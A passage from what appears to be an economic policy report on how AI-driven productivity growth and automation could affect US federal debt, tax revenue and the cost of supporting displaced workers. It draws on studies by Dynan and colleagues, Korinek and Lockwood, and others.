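| Inequality rises | 0.5 | None | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Jobs disappear and new ones emerge | 0.5 | 2% | Richest fifth | 126 |
| Capital wins, with permanent job losses | 1.0 | 6% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 126 |

When everyone gains, the debt is 39 points lower than in the CBO projection, about half the expected rise. Higher tax revenue accounts for only 2 of those points, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than GDP. Pensions already being paid rise only with prices, for example, and the projections assume that spending on areas such as defence, transport and education will grow more slowly than the economy. Dynan and colleagues doubt that Congress would let spending in these areas fall behind, because most of it has kept pace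 with GDP for decades. The lower debt therefore depends partly on the assumption that the government will not spend the proceeds of growth, and a new programme for displaced workers would spend some of them.

If the extra income goes to the richest fifth, the debt falls by 49 points, because the federal government takes an average of 25.9 percent of their income, compared with 20.6 percent for all households. With twice the productivity growth, the debt falls by 94 points, to less than it is today, if the top fifth receives the extra income as a mixture of pay and profits. If all of it goes to capital instead, the debt falls by only 49 points, because Dynan and colleagues assume the government collects just 15 percent of that income.

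None of these figures includes the cost of new support. If interest and growth rates were equal, a programme that grew steadily to 3.1 percent of GDP over the 30 years would add about 47 points to the debt, using up nearly all of the 49. The actual need could be much greater. In the scenario where capital wins, GDP ends up 35 percent higher than it would have been and all of the increase goes to capital. A labour share of 60 percent would then fall to about 44 percent, a shift five times as large as the one in the running example.

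Such a shift would give more income to people who save a lot of it. Dynan and colleagues say this raises the risk that demand will be too low for long periods, not only in recessions, but they do not explore that risk further. They assume that machines make up for the lost work and GDP keeps growing. In the trap that Fornaro and Wolf describe, output settles well below what the technology allows, so tax revenue would also be lower than in these projections.

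Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, look at the next ten years and include some of the costs that AI itself could cause. They find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent by 2036, with growth mattering far more than any other variable. That is a saving of $2.2 trillion, according to Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*. Five side effects could take back more than half of it:

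- Better medicine helps people live longer, adding up to 3 million people of retirement age by 2036 who draw pensions and health benefits.
- About 6 million fewer people work, so more of them need income support.
- Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.
- Interest rates rise, adding about $60 billion a year to the cost of the debt.
- Military competition over AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over a decade.

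A more pessimistic opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes a model in which faster productivity growth raises the government's borrowing costs because firms compete for capital to build data centres, while richer consumers spend more on health care, where productivity hardly improves. The second effect resembles Baumol's cost disease.

### A tax system built on wages

The US government relies on taxing pay. Individual income taxes bring in 8.6 percent of GDP and payroll taxes 5.7 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for corporate income taxes. The top income tax rate on pay is 37 percent, compared with 21 percent on corporate profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, and much capital sits in retirement accounts and charitable endowments that the government taxes lightly or not at all, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026).

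How much revenue the government loses to automation depends on the kind of profit that replaces the wages. Employers and workers together pay $153 in payroll tax on $1,000 of ordinary wages, before any income tax. At the rates Dynan and colleagues use, the government collects about $60 on $1,000 of ordinary returns from new equipment, but about $280 on the same amount of unusually high profits or returns on existing assets. If the insurer replaces its claims handlers and earns only a normal return on the computers, the government loses a lot of revenue. If the insurer becomes a near-monopoly, the government might collect more than before, particularly if the handlers were not highly paid.

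Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out how much a government could raise from wages alone as machines take over. A higher tax rate brings in more from each hour of work but persuades people to work fewer hours. With a capital share of income α and a labour supply elasticity ε, which measures how strongly people's hours respond to their after-tax pay, the most that a tax on labour can raise as a share of output is

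(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

With ε at 0.5, a tax on labour can raise at most 46 percent of output when the capital share is 0.40 and 26 percent when it is 0.70. US taxes at all levels of government amount to about 25 percent of GDP. By this report's calculation, a labour tax could no longer raise that much once the capital share passed 0.71, and by then it would be taking 87.5 percent of every wage. Revenue in dollars might still grow if AI made the economy much larger, but the incomes that voters compared their benefits with would grow too.

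Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption. A consumption tax reaches people whether they live on wages, dividends or old savings, and a constant rate does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whenever they spend. Replacing all current US taxes would take a rate of about 37.5 percent. They also favour taxing economic rents, which are returns above what an owner needs to go ahead with an investment, such as the income from land or a monopoly. Taxing rents does not discourage useful investment, but tax officials find rents hard to identify. If AI systems eventually consumed much of what the economy produced, a tax on human consumption would not cover that consumption, and Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the capital itself, at perhaps 4 percent a year.

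This advice suits an economy with adequate demand, as in their model, but it would do little for the slump in the running example. Workers there do about 85 percent of all consumption, so they would pay about 85 percent of a flat consumption tax. They make up 90 percent of the population, so they would receive 90 percent of an equal payment to everyone. Each dollar of tax would therefore move only about 5 cents from owners to workers. A consumption tax that exempted a moderate amount of spending, an option Dynan and colleagues mention, would move much more.

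Taxing AI directly is more controversial. ITIF's *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), from a think tank that promotes technology, argues that taxes on computing or automation would make useful technology more expensive, and that governments should not assume AI will quickly destroy the labour tax base. Korinek and Lockwood partly agree, since they would tax AI services when consumers buy them but not when businesses use them in production. In the model of seven competing firms, by contrast, a tax on each automated task was the only remedy that stopped firms from automating too much, although it could also slow the shift to cheaper production that makes support affordable.

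### The bill for lost wages

Wages and salaries in the United States come to about 42 percent of GDP, or $13.4 trillion in 2026. The table shows this report's estimate of the cost of replacing all the pay of people who lost their jobs, assuming they had earned the average wage. The 2 and 6 percent cases match the job losses in Dynan and colleagues' scenarios.

| Workers who lose their jobs | Cost a year | Share of GDP | Share of federal revenue | Payroll tax lost |
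|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $268 billion | 0.8% | 5% | $37 billion |
| 6% | $804 billion | 2.5% | 14% | $110 billion |
| 20% | $2.7 trillion | 8.4% | 48% | $365 billion |

Replacing half of each wage, as unemployment insurance roughly does, would cost half as much. In a slump, the government would also recover a little over a quarter of each dollar through taxes, assuming a multiplier of 1.1 and a tax rate of 25 percent, as in the version of the example with saving and imports. It would recover almost nothing at full employment.

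The Budget Lab at Yale estimates that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by $216 billion in 2030, according to Axios. That would replace the full wages of about 1.4 percent of workers if the government used none of it to reduce the deficit, which the CBO expects to be $2.2 trillion that year. Supporting 6 percent of workers would cost about as much as the 2.33 percent of GDP that Auerbach and Gale say is needed to control the existing debt. Doing both would take nearly 5 percent of GDP, or more than a quarter of current federal revenue.

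A universal payment costs much more because most recipients still have jobs. Dynan and colleagues estimate that paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, close to the federal government's total yearly revenue.

These sums are large for the current tax system but not for an economy in which AI has raised output by a third. In the scenario where capital wins, an extra 10 percent tax on the new capital income would bring in about 2.6 percent of GDP after 30 years, roughly enough to replace the wages lost in that scenario. The tax would discourage some investment, and some capital would probably move abroad unless other countries did the same.

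### Borrowing now or waiting for the growth

People in 2050 could pay some of the cost, since AI may make them much richer than people today. Dynan and colleagues explain that a planner who cared about everyone equally might want people to consume some of the future gains early. But if AI made investment very profitable, the same planner might want people to consume less now and invest more. Dynan and colleagues conclude that Congress cannot use this argument to decide whether to run larger or smaller deficits.

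A stronger reason to act early is that waiting does harm. American politicians largely debated the "China shock", the loss of factory jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s, after the damage had become entrenched. If AI concentrates income among a small group of owners, they may also have enough political influence to block new taxes by the time the evidence is clear.

Borrowing early is risky because the growth may not come. In a forecast reported by The News, US debt reaches about 120 percent of GDP by the late 2030s if AI raises growth to 3 percent a year, and 180 percent if AI disappoints and investors demand higher interest rates. The forecaster thinks AI success is more likely, but that it would only give the government more time. Reason (2026) calls betting the country's finances on AI "wishful thinking", and points out that even the technology boom of the late 1990s raised productivity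 growth by only about 1 percentage point.

Early borrowing is also badly timed in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation, because it competes with private investment while firms are still building machines. The United States in late 2026 looked much closer to that phase than to the period of weak demand that follows.

A government could still support the handler during the boom by raising taxes, and could borrow to pay for more support if a slump followed. Supporting the 2 percent of workers who lose their jobs in the milder scenario would take taxes of less than 1 percent of GDP.

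Dynan and colleagues suggest starting small programmes that Congress could expand, or writing triggers into law. A trigger based on capital's share of income could start public purchases of company shares, so that the public would own part of the capital whose income was replacing wages. A later Congress would find it harder to give up the shares than to cut a tax rate, and companies have less reason to hide profits from their own shareholders than from tax authorities. But if the government borrowed to buy the shares and AI disappointed, it would lose both tax revenue and the value of the shares.

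Douglas Elmendorf, one of the three economists and a former director of the CBO, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with what AI would do to taxes and spending.
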